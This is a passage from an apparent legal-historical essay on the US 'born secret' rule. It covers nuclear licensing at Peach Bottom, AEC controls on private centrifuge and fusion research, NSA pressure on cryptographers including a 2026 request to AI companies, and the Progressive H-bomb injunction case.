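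The company took two years to persuade the NRC. It submitted a plan in August 1987, but the staff set it aside in October because the company had not dealt with its failure to find and fix problems. The company then reorganized its management and sent a new plan in two parts, which it revised in April 1988. The staff accepted the plan that October but still wanted to check that it was working. A memo on a commissioner's visit in March 1989, filed with Stello's paper, describes new managers at every level from shift manager to chief executive, about half of them from outside the company.

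In August 1988, the NRC's *Order and Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalty* (1988) also proposed fines of $1.25 million for the company and $500 to $1,000 for each of 33 present or former operators. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed* reported that the agency had never before fined individual operators.

In April 1989 the commissioners voted 3–0 to lift the order, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. The shutdown ended on May 22, 1989, for Unit 2 and December 11, 1989, for Unit 3, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*. By then Unit 3 had been idle for more than two years and eight months. The order may not have caused all of that idle time, since the company was also replacing some of the reactor's piping.

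The company kept its licenses throughout. A suspension let the NRC stop the plant without first proving grounds for revocation, and the prospect of reopening gave the company a reason to cooperate. The Act provided no compensation for the lost output, because the government had neither taken the plant nor run it. That left the company and Pennsylvania's utility regulators to argue over who should pay for replacement electricity.

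Outsiders had less influence than section 189 might suggest. The NRC held public meetings near the plant, but when petitioners asked for formal hearings on how the problems had arisen, the commissioners declined, citing inspection reports that already covered the subject. The only opportunity for a hearing considered in NRC (1988) concerned the license amendments the company needed for its new management structure.

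The case shows that a regulator with a licensing system can halt a large industrial operation within days. The NRC's power to inspect was less effective. One of its inspectors had seen an apparently sleeping operator almost two years earlier, but the agency learned how common the problem was only from the tip. GAO also found that the NRC had no set criteria for what it or a company should do after a shutdown. Without such criteria, an owner cannot know in advance what will be enough to reopen.

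### Matching the provisions to the five powers

The table groups the main provisions of both Acts by the power they grant. The numbers refer to sections of each Act as Congress passed it.

| Power | 1946 Act | 1954 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid publication | Restricted Data rules (10) | Restricted Data rules (141–146, 224–227) |
| Stop development | Bans on private production of fissionable material (4) and on private weapons (6); licenses for devices (7) | Licenses for reactors and production plants (101); licenses for material (53, 57); ban on private weapons (92) |
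| Withdraw a system in use | Recall of material (5); revocation at any time (7) | Suspension in a declared emergency (108); safety orders (161); revocation on listed grounds (186) |
| Take possession | Title to material, and requisition of ore and plants (5); taking of patents (11) | Title to material until 1964 (52); requisition of plants and ore (43, 66); recapture of material and operation of plants (108, 186, 188) |
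| Inspect | Reports and inspections (10); reports of inventions (11) | Reports of inventions (151); reports, inspections and subpoenas (161) |

The born-secret rule provides only one of the five powers. Nearly all the rest come from licensing and control of nuclear material. The NRC shut down two reactors at Peach Bottom without any dispute over secret information.

Control of material was especially effective because it applied at such an early stage. The 1946 Act required the AEC to give researchers enough fissionable material for widespread independent work, but never enough for any one of them to make a bomb. That limit is probably why Congress could safely leave weapons research legal.

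Secrecy held back some work, as the companies' complaints in 1953 showed. A license would have been of little use to a firm that did not know how to design a reactor. Secrecy mattered more against foreign governments, which did not need an American license to build a bomb. Within the United States, it mostly delayed people who lacked the information.

The licensing system also depended on reactors being large, fixed in place, and fueled by material that few people can make. A data center used to train a frontier model is similarly large and fixed, and its chips are scarce. But the same chips are also widely used for ordinary computing, so requiring a license to possess them would affect many businesses that have nothing to do with frontier AI.

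## Private research inside the rule, and cryptography outside it

Officials have applied the born-secret rule to private companies and individuals since the early 1960s, but almost never in court. They usually asked a company to stop its research or accept secrecy under a contract, and the company usually agreed. It is hard to tell from the nuclear cases alone how much of this cooperation was due to the statute. Cryptography, the study of codes and ciphers, offers a comparison because Congress has never made it born secret. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own, has nonetheless sought influence over private research in the field since the 1970s.

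### How the AEC avoided the question

The AEC knew early that private work would be a legal problem. In the summer of 1947 it discussed the scope of the restricted data section with the Justice Department. The Attorney General replied that Congress seemed to have meant the section to cover all atomic development, whoever sponsored it. But he admitted that applying it to private work raised difficulties, and suggested that Congress could remove the doubt by adding the words "whatever the source or origin". The AEC sent his letter to its oversight committee in Congress, and nothing further happened. Richard Hewlett, the Department of Energy's chief historian, described the exchange in a study included in the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980).

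Through the 1950s, the AEC let companies handle Restricted Data only under a contract or an access permit. Both required the company to agree to secrecy, so nobody had to decide whether the statute could impose secrecy on a company that hadn't agreed. Most of the companies were working on power reactors, where a leak was more likely to cost American firms sales than to help anyone build a bomb.

In March 1950 the AEC also informally asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article by the physicist Hans Bethe on the hydrogen bomb. According to Quist, the magazine removed several sentences and destroyed the printing plates for them, along with 3,000 copies it had already printed.

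### The centrifuge companies

In 1960, several American companies began to explore research on the gas centrifuge, a machine that enriches uranium. If the machine worked well, a country could make bomb material cheaply in a small, easily hidden plant. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) describes AEC studies from the period, which warned that building a secret plant would not be very difficult. But private companies in Western Europe had already done much of the recent research, and the US government wanted American firms to win the export market. Turning the American companies away would have left them behind foreign competitors.

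The AEC decided to extend its access permits to centrifuge data. In return for access, a company had to give the AEC all the technical data it produced and license its inventions to the government for a royalty. The AEC's staff soon noticed that a company that did not want the government's data would have neither obligation. The final regulation, which took effect on April 20, 1961, applied the same terms whether or not a company wanted the data.

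Several companies questioned the AEC's right to their technical data. The AEC could hardly claim that the companies had agreed to secrecy in exchange for access, since the terms now covered companies that did not want access. Hewlett concludes that the AEC was relying on the born-secret rule without announcing it. The regulation implied that anyone doing serious centrifuge research would produce Restricted Data, and that the AEC could control the results for that reason alone.

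The AEC later turned against private centrifuge research. By 1964 its own contractors had moved well ahead of the private companies, and its staff thought it prudent to cut off private access to the government's data. Sometime in the mid-to-late 1960s, the AEC asked four companies that had held access permits to stop their centrifuge research. Quist reports that all four complied. He counts the case against *The Progressive* as the government's only lawsuit over Restricted Data against a private party that refused to cooperate.

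Nothing in the born-secret rule forbids research, but the companies had good reasons to comply. Unlike a physicist working alone, a company has to share its results with engineers, suppliers and customers. The AEC held that nobody could share privately generated Restricted Data without authorization. If that was correct, the AEC could make a company's project unworkable by withholding authorization, even if prosecutors could not have convicted anyone under section 224. The company would also have needed a license to build an enrichment plant. A secrecy rule can therefore stop a commercial project in practice, at least when the same agency also controls other approvals the project needs.

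### The regulation the AEC never issued

By the autumn of 1963, the AEC's classification staff doubted that the permit system was enough. Some companies had contracts to develop nuclear devices abroad. Others were developing equipment that was meant for non-nuclear uses but would also be useful for making bomb material. The staff proposed a new regulation, Part 26, that would require anyone who wanted to share privately generated Restricted Data to get a permit from the AEC. In their 1964 draft, they stated openly that the statutory definition covered information from people who had never taken part in government atomic work.

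The staff also considered banning private persons from sharing or receiving any centrifuge data. They rejected this because it would have raised too directly the question of whether the government was taking property without due process and compensation. Franklin Parks, the AEC lawyer who handled the permit rules, concluded that the government would not have to pay compensation.

The Justice Department was harder to satisfy. In June 1965 Wayne Barrett, of its Office of Legal Counsel, told Parks that the department was not sure the Act applied to private data. Barrett thought that if Congress had meant to take such a drastic step, it would have said so at the start of the Act, where it justified its other controls on private activity. He then went through the sections that the AEC relied on:

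- Section 141 tells the AEC to control the dissemination of Restricted Data, but Barrett read this as a statement of policy that gave the agency no power over anyone.
- Section 145 requires contractors and license holders to promise in writing to keep the data from people without clearance. To Barrett, this implied that the AEC had no control over people who had made no such promise.
- Section 161(i) allows regulations to protect data that a person "received" in connection with an activity authorized under the Act, which does not describe a private discovery.
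- Barrett thought the criminal provisions were aimed at treasonable conduct and conspiracies, and so gave doubtful support to a permit system.

Parks conceded that these arguments had "substantial merit" but answered them mainly on historical grounds. Congress wrote the Act when the country was preoccupied with protecting the secret of the bomb, and he argued that Barrett was reading each section in isolation from that purpose.

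In 1966, Justice Department officials agreed that the regulation would be adequate if the AEC removed its references to criminal penalties. The AEC based the revised version on its general rulemaking power, which carried no such penalties, and warned of court injunctions instead. It published this version for comment in spring 1967. The New York City Bar Association replied that Congress had never clearly considered private data, because important private research began only after the 1954 Act. The association called the AEC's reading of the definition "fragile support" for such a large limit on private rights, and also concluded that the regulation was unconstitutional. The American Civil Liberties Union objected to the regulation as a prior restraint.

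The AEC's lawyers tried to answer complaints of vagueness by defining the secret subjects more precisely, but staff members then complained that precise definitions left loopholes through which Restricted Data could be disclosed. The AEC published a second version in December 1967, which did not satisfy the critics either. Even the Atomic Industrial Forum, which represented the nuclear industry and had been friendly to earlier drafts, wrote that the Act did not expressly authorize the AEC to issue the regulation. It suggested that the AEC ask Congress for clearer powers. In January 1969 the commissioners sent the legal questions out for another study, and they never issued Part 26.

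The AEC's lawyers therefore knew that its claim over private research was open to serious challenge. They still believed the claim was sound, and the agency never gave it up, but over five years it failed to turn the claim into a regulation.

### KMS Industries and the return to contracts

Later in 1969, a Michigan company called KMS Industries consulted the AEC about its research on laser fusion, which uses powerful lasers to heat small pellets of fuel until they release nuclear energy. KMS was working on controlled reactions, not weapons, but the AEC decided that the research could also apply to hydrogen bomb design, which made the results Restricted Data. Bryan Siebert, a former head of the Energy Department's classification office, later told Secrecy News, a newsletter on government secrecy, that officials had considered some of the company's technology classified.

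Part 26 would have given the AEC a procedure for this situation. Without it, the agency went back to what it called no-fund contracts, under which the government paid nothing and the company agreed to follow the government's secrecy rules. Private fusion research could go on, but the AEC controlled who learned of the results.

Two years earlier, the AEC's General Counsel had advised against using these contracts as a general system. He thought it "very unorthodox" for the government, which normally issues rules and orders, to require private people to sign contracts. Each contract also depended on terms that both sides would accept. The contracts avoided a legal challenge to the AEC's authority, but if the AEC published no standards for their terms, it could not assure companies of equal treatment, and that might violate the First Amendment.

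A patent application shows how long these controls could delay a private inventor. In July 1970 Keith Brueckner, a physicist associated with KMS, applied for a patent on fuel pellets for controlled fusion. The government treated the application as Restricted Data, and the Patent Office placed it under a secrecy order that October. The order lasted four years. The Patent Office then refused the patent because it considered the pellet an atomic weapon. An appeals court reversed that decision in June 1980 because the invention had uses other than weapons. By then the Energy Department was supporting Brueckner in the case.

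### Student papers

The best-known private case involves John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who in 1976 used only public information to write a paper on designing an atomic bomb. Zhang and Henderson write in *AI "Born Secret"?* that the government classified the paper and made it illegal to distribute. Later accounts often repeat this story, but it deserves some caution. In 1980, Representative Paul McCloskey described the cases of nine people, three of them private citizens, whose writings on nuclear weapons the Energy Department had tried to keep secret, and Phillips was not among them. Whether or not the government classified his paper, the born-secret rule requires no official act to make information secret.

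McCloskey described a similar student case. In May 1978 Dmitri Rotow, a Harvard student, found a nuclear weapon document in the public library at Los Alamos and wrote a paper about it. The department classified his paper. A year later Rotow returned to the library to do research for the American Civil Liberties Union and copied another document, which the government had declassified by mistake.

In both cases the student had already finished the paper, so the government could no longer stop the work and could only try to keep other people from reading it. Energy Department officials told Congress in 1980 that the Act does not prohibit merely possessing Restricted Data. The House Committee on Government Operations took their testimony to mean that officials could not make private citizens submit their work for clearance, even if the citizens suspected it was secret. A student could therefore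 write such a paper without officials ever hearing of it.

### SILEX

Inventors of new ways to enrich uranium were easier to find because the Act required them to report their work or apply for a patent. The AEC's 1972 notice on isotope separation also told "any person" working in the field to contact the agency after demonstrating a process. Andrew Weston-Dawkes, then head of the Energy Department's classification office, told Secrecy News that officials had long approached private companies about work that might need review.

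Quist records that the private laser process in the Secretary of Energy's 2001 ruling was Separation of Isotopes by Laser Excitation, or SILEX. The ruling relied on the part of the definition that covers the production of special nuclear material. Officials had classified private work before. Weston-Dawkes recalled at least one case besides KMS, involving a different laser enrichment process.

The ruling does not seem to have ended the project. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) and other groups argued against adopting SILEX because it might help nuclear weapons spread, and they would have had little reason to do so if the Secretary's decision had already stopped the technology. As with KMS, the government was mainly concerned with who could learn about the process, whereas in the centrifuge cases it also asked the companies to give up their research.

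### Secrecy orders for inventions

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 is the closest thing to a born-secret rule outside the nuclear field. It requires the Patent Office to keep an invention secret and withhold the patent if the head of a defense agency believes that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security". The law covers any technology, including cryptography, and applies to inventors who have never worked for the government.

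Congress first authorized secrecy orders in 1917 as a wartime measure. In 1951 it let orders remain in force without review until six months after the end of the national emergency President Truman had declared over Korea. The emergency formally lasted for decades, so this arrangement continued until March 1979. The number of orders in force rose from 3,435 in mid-1951 to 6,149 at the end of 1958, and was still about 3,500 in 1980.

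An inventor under a secrecy order can ask for compensation, but the House Committee on Government Operations called this right "more illusory than real". It counted 29 claims to the Defense Department since 1945, about one for every thousand orders that the military's patent board had requested. The department had rejected ten of the claims. The agencies argued that an inventor had lost nothing if the invention was useful only to the government and the government did not use it. By 1980 no court had reviewed whether any secrecy order was appropriate.

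The government can impose a secrecy order only on someone who applies for a patent. An inventor who doesn't want a patent can publish freely but loses control over the invention. Professors usually gain more from a published paper than from a patent, so this gap matters a great deal for academic research. The Atomic Energy Act closes it for nuclear inventions by requiring inventors to report them. In 1980, the Energy Department had 76 secrecy orders on privately owned applications. Its officials could remember only one order in the previous fourteen years on a private invention that was not Restricted Data.

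President Carter's 1978 order on classification also barred agencies from classifying private research that used no classified information, unless the government acquired an ownership interest in it. The order did not change the Atomic Energy Act or the Invention Secrecy Act. An official who wanted to keep a professor's paper on codes secret could therefore use neither the ordinary classification system nor the born-secret rule.

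### The NSA and the academic cryptographers

In the 1970s, university researchers began publishing serious work on encryption, which until then had been largely a government specialty. In 1977 J. A. Meyer, whom journalists soon identified as an NSA employee, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society that published some of this work. He warned that publication could violate arms export rules and expose authors and publishers to prosecution.

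The export rules were a weak basis for stopping publication. In May 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel wrote an opinion on whether the government could apply them to public cryptography under the First Amendment. The House Committee on Government Operations later cited this opinion when it urged the State Department to rewrite the rules to meet constitutional objections. The cryptographer Daniel Bernstein challenged the rules in court in the 1990s.

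The NSA also used secrecy orders and research funding. In April 1978, at the agency's request, the Patent Office imposed a secrecy order on an invention by George Davida, a professor. The committee blamed the NSA for leaving such decisions to subordinates and recommended that its director make them personally. It also advised the National Science Foundation, which funded much of the university research, to reject the NSA's attempts to get involved in the foundation's cryptography programs. The NSA had more success influencing the technical standards for commercial encryption.

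Researchers often sent their manuscripts to the NSA voluntarily. According to the committee, the agency usually answered that it would prefer them not to publish but could not explain why. The committee warned that the NSA would use up researchers' goodwill if it did not distinguish dangerous papers from harmless ones.

Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, the NSA's director, convened an internal panel that considered asking Congress for a new law but decided it had no realistic chance of passing. The agency turned to voluntary review. By 1980 a study group of the American Council on Education, which represents universities, had drafted a proposal for researchers to send papers to the NSA before publication. Quist quotes the philosopher Sissela Bok, who saw this as an attempt to extend the born-secret idea to cryptography by agreement instead of by law.

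The voluntary system lasted about a decade. Its main weakness was that authors could ignore the NSA's advice. Martin Hellman, a Stanford cryptographer, pointed out that even if journals refused a paper, the author could still present the results in a public talk. The system broke down as businesses and the public found more uses for encryption and the number of researchers grew. Authors who depended on publishing quickly had less reason to wait for an agency they had never worked with. Steven Aftergood, who studied government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, still judged voluntary review the best compromise the participants had found.

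### The request to OpenAI and Anthropic

In early December 2026, the NSA turned its attention to private cryptography research again. The New York Times reported that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography work, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). It also reportedly asked them to limit further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency.

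On December 5, the companies described their findings in the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). While testing unreleased AI models, each company had separately discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government about the weaknesses before announcing them publicly. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods, and said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had also restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause in research.

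The NSA therefore seems to have got part of what it wanted. The dangerous details stayed secret, at least for now, which is the first thing a born-secret rule would have required. It is hard to know how much of this was a response to the agency, because both companies had their own reasons to be careful. Publishing an attack on internet security could have harmed their customers and damaged their reputations.

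A born-secret law for cryptography would have changed the NSA's position mainly on the second part of its request. The companies could legally continue their research, as KMS did, but every employee working on the problem would need government authorization to see the results. The companies would have to accept this restriction or stop the work. In practice, it could produce something close to the small, coordinated team the NSA reportedly asked for.

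### What the statute added to a request

The nuclear statute's clearest advantage was that it led private researchers to approach the government. Inventors had to report their discoveries, and KMS consulted the AEC before officials had to seek it out. In cryptography, the NSA depended on what researchers chose to patent, publish or send it. The agency presumably heard about the 2026 findings early only because two companies decided to tell the government.

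The Atomic Energy Act also gave officials more bargaining power. The AEC could demand a centrifuge company's technical data and a license to its inventions, and it could expect a fusion company to sign a secrecy contract that provided no funding. The government could seek an injunction against anyone who refused to cooperate, as it did against *The Progressive*. The NSA, by contrast, could offer cryptographers little in return for cooperation and had no general penalty for those who refused.

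Requests still achieved a good deal. Cryptographers submitted papers for about ten years under a system with no legal force. The four centrifuge companies gave up their research without a court order, but they knew the AEC controlled the permits and licenses they would need, so their compliance is weaker evidence of what a request alone can do.

The number of people involved probably mattered as much as the law. The AEC had to persuade four centrifuge companies, and the NSA reportedly approached two AI developers. Voluntary review failed once cryptography had spread through universities and industry around the world. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser expects the new discoveries to spread too. She supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume the results will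 stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

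## United States v. Progressive: the only court test of the born-secret rule

In March 1979, the government asserted its claim to control private nuclear information in court by suing *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, to stop it from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. Court orders kept the article out of print for more than six months. The government then dropped the case before an appeals court could review the trial judge's decision.

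### From the assignment to the injunction

*The Progressive* had a circulation of about 40,000. In 1978 its editor, Erwin Knoll, and its managing editor, Samuel Day, commissioned the freelance journalist Howard Morland to write about secrecy in American nuclear weapons production. Morland had a degree in economics and five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry. Over about six months he studied public sources, toured weapons plants with the Energy Department's permission, and interviewed employees, usually telling them who he was and what he was writing. He had no security clearance and had never seen a classified weapons document, though someone may have accidentally told him a secret in conversation. Morland (2005) told a law school symposium that he was a nuclear weapons abolitionist for both practical and moral reasons.

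Day sent drafts to outside reviewers, and one reached George Rathjens, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Rathjens had challenged his graduate students for years to design a workable hydrogen bomb, and none had succeeded. He urged the editors not to publish, and when they dismissed his advice, he sent the draft to the Energy Department.

The editors also delivered a copy of the article to the department themselves on February 27, 1979, with a letter asking officials to verify its technical accuracy, according to the trial judge, Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*. On March 1 the department's general counsel telephoned to say that the article contained Restricted Data and that publishing it would injure the United States and help other nations. Officials met the editors the next day and offered to help rewrite the secret passages so that the rest could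 appear. *The H-Bomb Case* recounts that the meeting ended without resolution. On March 7 the magazine's lawyer said it would publish the article unless the government promptly obtained a restraining order.

The government sued the next day. The only federal judge in that part of Wisconsin was a friend of the magazine and withdrew, so the case went to Judge Robert Warren in Milwaukee. Warren issued a temporary restraining order on March 9. He said he would think long and hard before giving a hydrogen bomb to Idi Amin, then the dictator of Uganda.

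At the main hearing, on March 26, Warren proposed that two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a lawyer spend ten days trying to negotiate the cuts. He gave both sides until two o'clock that afternoon to accept. They did not agree, and he issued a preliminary injunction to last until a full trial. A news report from the time, *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb*, described this as the first time a US court had in effect censored the press.

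### Publication elsewhere

Others soon began to print similar material. Joe Manning, a reporter for the *Milwaukee Sentinel*, researched his articles in the public libraries of Milwaukee and Waukegan, Illinois, and published them on April 30 and May 1. The case also came to involve the weapons report that Dmitri Rotow copied at the Los Alamos library and a second, equally sensitive report from the same open shelves. The defendants asked Warren to lift the injunction because the secret was out, and he refused on June 15.

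The defendants took the case to the federal appeals court in Chicago. The court declined to speed it up because the magazine's lawyers had waived the right to a fast review. Knoll and Morland learned of the waiver only from the court.

Scientists at Argonne National Laboratory had written to Senator John Glenn to complain that the government's court papers confirmed that Morland's design was largely correct. The Energy Department classified their letter. *The Daily Californian*, a student newspaper at Berkeley, printed excerpts on June 11, and the department moved to prevent further publication. The newspaper printed the whole letter two days later.

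The last leak came from Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby. On August 27 he wrote to Senator Charles Percy describing a bomb design he had worked out from public sources without seeing Morland's article, and he gave copies to several newspapers. The department declared the letter secret and obtained a restraining order against the student newspaper *The Daily Californian*. On September 16 the *Madison Press Connection*, a newspaper in *The Progressive*'s city, printed the letter anyway. The government then moved to dismiss its cases against *The Progressive* and *The Daily Californian* as moot.

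The appeals court dismissed the appeal on October 1, and Morland's article appeared in the November 1979 issue. A year later the Justice Department announced that it would not prosecute anyone over either case.

### The test Warren had to apply

Because the government was asking for a prior restraint, Warren had to apply the First Amendment as well as the Atomic Energy Act. The leading case was *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), in which the Supreme Court struck down a state court's order against a newspaper. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that the Constitution allows prior restraints only in exceptional cases, such as stopping a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime.

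In 1971 the Nixon administration relied on that exception when it tried to keep *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War. The newspapers won six to three. The justices in the majority did not agree on one test. In the best-known version, Potter Stewart, joined by Byron White, would have allowed an injunction only if publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people".

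Warren said the government had met Stewart's test, but he described it as requiring "grave, direct, immediate and irreparable harm", leaving out the word "surely". He also wrote that a "likelihood" of such an injury would justify an injunction. Judges normally consider likelihoods at this early stage, when they ask whether the side seeking the order will probably win at trial. But Stewart's test was itself a limit on what judges may do before publication, and its requirement of near certainty means little if a judge can satisfy it by finding only that harm is likely.

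### Did the Act cover the article?

The government argued that Morland's article could be Restricted Data even if it was entirely his own work, because Congress had made such information "classified at birth". Judge Warren quoted the statutory definition and accepted that parts of the article fell within it. He did not discuss whether Congress had meant to cover private work, the question on which the Justice Department had challenged the AEC's lawyers in 1965.

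Judge Warren spent much of the opinion on whether the ideas were already public. Under a strict born-secret rule, earlier publication would not affect their legal status, but it greatly affects how much harm a new article would cause. Warren assumed that the rule applied to private authors, but he stopped Morland's article on the narrower ground that it revealed something new and dangerous. A later judge could accept that ground without deciding that all privately created nuclear data are secret.

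The Act also required a communication, and James Goodale, an executive vice president of the New York Times Company, argued three days before the hearing that publishing did not count as one. In *‘Born Classified’*, Goodale (1979) compared the Act with the Espionage Act, which punishes anyone who "communicates" defense information. The trial judge in the Pentagon Papers case had found that Congress did not mean "communicates" to include publishing, partly because other sections of the Espionage Act used "publish" separately. Goodale suspected that Congress had copied the Atomic Energy Act's wording from the older law.

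Warren rejected this reading in one sentence without giving reasons, but he was probably right. The Atomic Energy Act also applies to anyone who "discloses" Restricted Data, and it is hard to see how a magazine could print a secret without disclosing it. Goodale acknowledged that he had not researched the Act's legislative history.

Warren's opinion is weaker on "reason to believe", the state of mind that section 224(b) requires. He found that the editors met this standard but did not explain which facts persuaded him. The best evidence was the warning officials had given the editors on March 1 and repeated the next day. Knoll swore he was "totally convinced" publication would benefit the country, but his sincerity was not a complete defense, because a person can have reason to believe something and not believe it.

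If an official warning is enough, however, the government can establish this part of the offense by telephoning the publisher. Scientists with relevant expertise had told the editors' lawyers that the article was harmless, and Warren wrote that wise and patriotic people held "diametrically opposite opinions" about the case. He did not explain why the editors should have believed the government's experts over their own.

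### Was the harm direct and immediate?

The evidence of harm consisted of written affidavits. Warren did not let the lawyers cross-examine the experts, and he turned down a proposal to appoint a panel of scientists because he thought it would only add opinions. Some affidavits were secret. The magazine's lawyers obtained security clearances to read these but could not discuss them with Knoll or Morland, who had refused clearances because they would have had to promise secrecy.

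The Secretaries of State and Defense swore for the government that publication would increase the spread of hydrogen bombs. The government's most impressive witness was Hans Bethe, the physicist whose *Scientific American* article the AEC had cut in 1950. Bethe wrote that sizeable parts of Morland's text should be Restricted Data and that he did not believe scientists outside the government's weapons programs knew the ideas in it. Excerpts from the affidavits, which *The Progressive* published as *The United States vs. The Progressive*, show that not every government witness could judge the physics, since one began by admitting to having no scientific training.

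Theodore Postol of Argonne answered for the magazine that any competent physicist could derive the same information from an encyclopedia article by Edward Teller, one of the bomb's inventors. Ray Kidder, a weapons designer at another government laboratory, also disputed the technical claims. Kidder had evaluated the hydrogen bombs that the United States tested in 1962, so Warren could not easily dismiss the defense as guesswork by outsiders.

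Warren described the danger in fairly modest terms. He thought the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes heavy industry and many skilled scientists. But he thought it "could possibly" help a medium-sized country move faster by helping it avoid dead ends. He noted that only five countries had the weapon twenty-six years after the first American explosion, and inferred that the basic ideas were hard to find.

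Warren therefore concluded that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. James Oakes, a federal appeals judge who had voted for the *Times* in 1971, argues in *The Doctrine of Prior Restraint Since the Pentagon Papers* (1982) that this does not follow. He thought Warren had relied on speculative harm of the kind the Supreme Court had refused to accept.

Oakes has the stronger argument. For the article to cause a disaster, a foreign government would have had to decide to build the bomb, have the industry to do so, learn something from Morland that its own scientists could not work out, and eventually use or threaten to use the weapon. That would take years and depend on other people's decisions at each step. Calling the harm "irreparable" is easy to defend, since no court can recall a published design, but calling it "immediate" is not.

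Later events offer only limited evidence of the article's effect. Experts dispute whether any country has developed a hydrogen bomb since 1979, so the weapons clearly did not spread rapidly. But the article might still have saved a government time without outsiders finding out.

### What counted as public

Goodale believed the government's theory had no natural limit. The government conceded that some of Morland's facts were public and objected to how he had combined them, but every invention combines known facts. Under that theory, an author who used only library books could not reliably know when the work had become secret.

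Warren answered that the author's skill in selecting and combining the facts could itself produce something new. He cited the British physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first atomic explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. The example shows that published material can contain information that most readers would miss, but also that a foreign weapons scientist might find it without Morland's help.

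The library reports made Warren's position harder to defend. On June 11 both sides agreed that one report revealed all three ideas that the government called the essential secret of the hydrogen bomb. In his second opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), Warren still held that the reports were not in the public domain, because officials had declassified them by mistake and removed them as soon as they noticed. He relied on a 1975 appeals court decision, which held that classified information enters the public domain only through official disclosure because readers are more likely to trust a government source than a rumor.

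The 1975 decision fits the Progressive case badly. The Los Alamos reports were official documents, so any foreign agent who read them would have had good reason to trust them. Morland had also signed no secrecy agreement, while the 1975 case concerned a former Central Intelligence Agency employee who had signed one, which the court treated as giving up his First Amendment rights.

Warren admitted that he could not tell whether foreign scientists or agents had seen the reports. He concluded that nobody had shown the injunction to be ineffective. But the government has to justify a prior restraint, so doubt about whether a secret is already lost should count against the government.

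Warren had a stronger argument about the newspaper and magazine articles. He had found in March that possibly two of the three ideas were already public, and that the third was the one that needed protection. The *Sentinel* mentioned the third idea only vaguely, as something the bomb's inventors "may have" done, so a reader could not have told whether the guess was right. Morland, by contrast, gave what Warren called an accurate and comprehensive account.

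### Technical detail and public debate

Warren saw "no plausible reason" why the public needed technical details of the bomb to debate nuclear policy. The government wanted to remove only certain passages, so Morland could still have written that secrecy was excessive and weapons production dangerous.

The editors, however, considered the details part of their argument. They wanted to prove that a reporter with little scientific training could find the country's most famous secret, and that secrecy therefore gave Americans a false sense of safety. If the magazine had removed the passages, readers would have had to trust that Morland had found the secret, and scientists with security clearances could not legally have confirmed his claim.

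The injunction also restricted more than the article. In a June radio interview for MPR (1979), Knoll said he could not discuss the article's specific contents or hint at them by confirming or denying what others had published. He said this made it difficult to explain the case to the public. Warren had expected an order against technical passages to leave the policy debate alone, but the order prevented one side from answering basic questions about its own case.

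### The cost of a mistake

Warren's central argument was what he called the "disparity of risk". Wrongly ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe its rights, but wrongly ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". A later court can undo censorship, but a nuclear war is irreversible and would also end its victims' freedom of speech.

His reasoning resembles a formula that Judge Learned Hand used in 1950 in *United States v. Dennis*, a case about Communist Party leaders. Hand asked whether the gravity of the evil, "discounted by its improbability", justified the restriction on speech. If *p* is the probability that publication leads to disaster, *L* is the loss if it does, and *C* is the harm done by suppressing the article, a judge following Hand would stop publication when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*.

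Warren described *L* and *C* at length but never estimated *p*. If *L* is the end of humanity and a judge treats that loss as practically unlimited, even a tiny probability is enough to justify restraining publication. Oakes warned that courts reasoning this way would always restrain publication when the possible disaster was large. In its brief to Warren, the Federation of American Scientists predicted similar conflicts over other technologies, such as genetic engineering.

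The argument better supports a short delay. Holding back a magazine article for a few weeks while experts examine it does relatively little harm, and the magazine can still publish if the government turns out to be wrong. But this injunction was set to last until the case was finally decided, and no trial ever took place.

### How Warren distinguished the Pentagon Papers

One of Warren's three reasons for treating *The Progressive* differently from the *Times* was that the Pentagon Papers described events from three to twenty years earlier, whereas Morland described a weapon still in use. This distinction is fair because the bomb's basic design, though also more than twenty years old, was still useful, unlike an old diplomatic cable.

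He also wrote that in 1971 the government had shown little more than possible embarrassment. That understates the government's earlier case, which predicted damage to relations with several countries and the exposure of military decision-making. Oakes recalled having doubts about one cable and some material on Thailand. The newspapers won because the danger was not certain or immediate enough, and the government had the same difficulty in 1979.

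Warren thought the most important difference was that Congress had passed a statute. Section 232 of the Atomic Energy Act authorized injunctions, as Goodale conceded, while the Espionage Act did not. This gave the government a much better answer to the objection that it was asking judges to invent a power of censorship. But Congress cannot authorize an order that the First Amendment forbids, so the government still had to prove the harm.

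Warren also said he would have granted the injunction even without the statute, which weakens the case as support for the born-secret rule.

The government's position was worse in one respect than in 1971, when Daniel Ellsberg had given the newspapers the government's own documents. Morland had written his own article, and Warren found no theft or breach of trust.

### What the decision is worth as precedent

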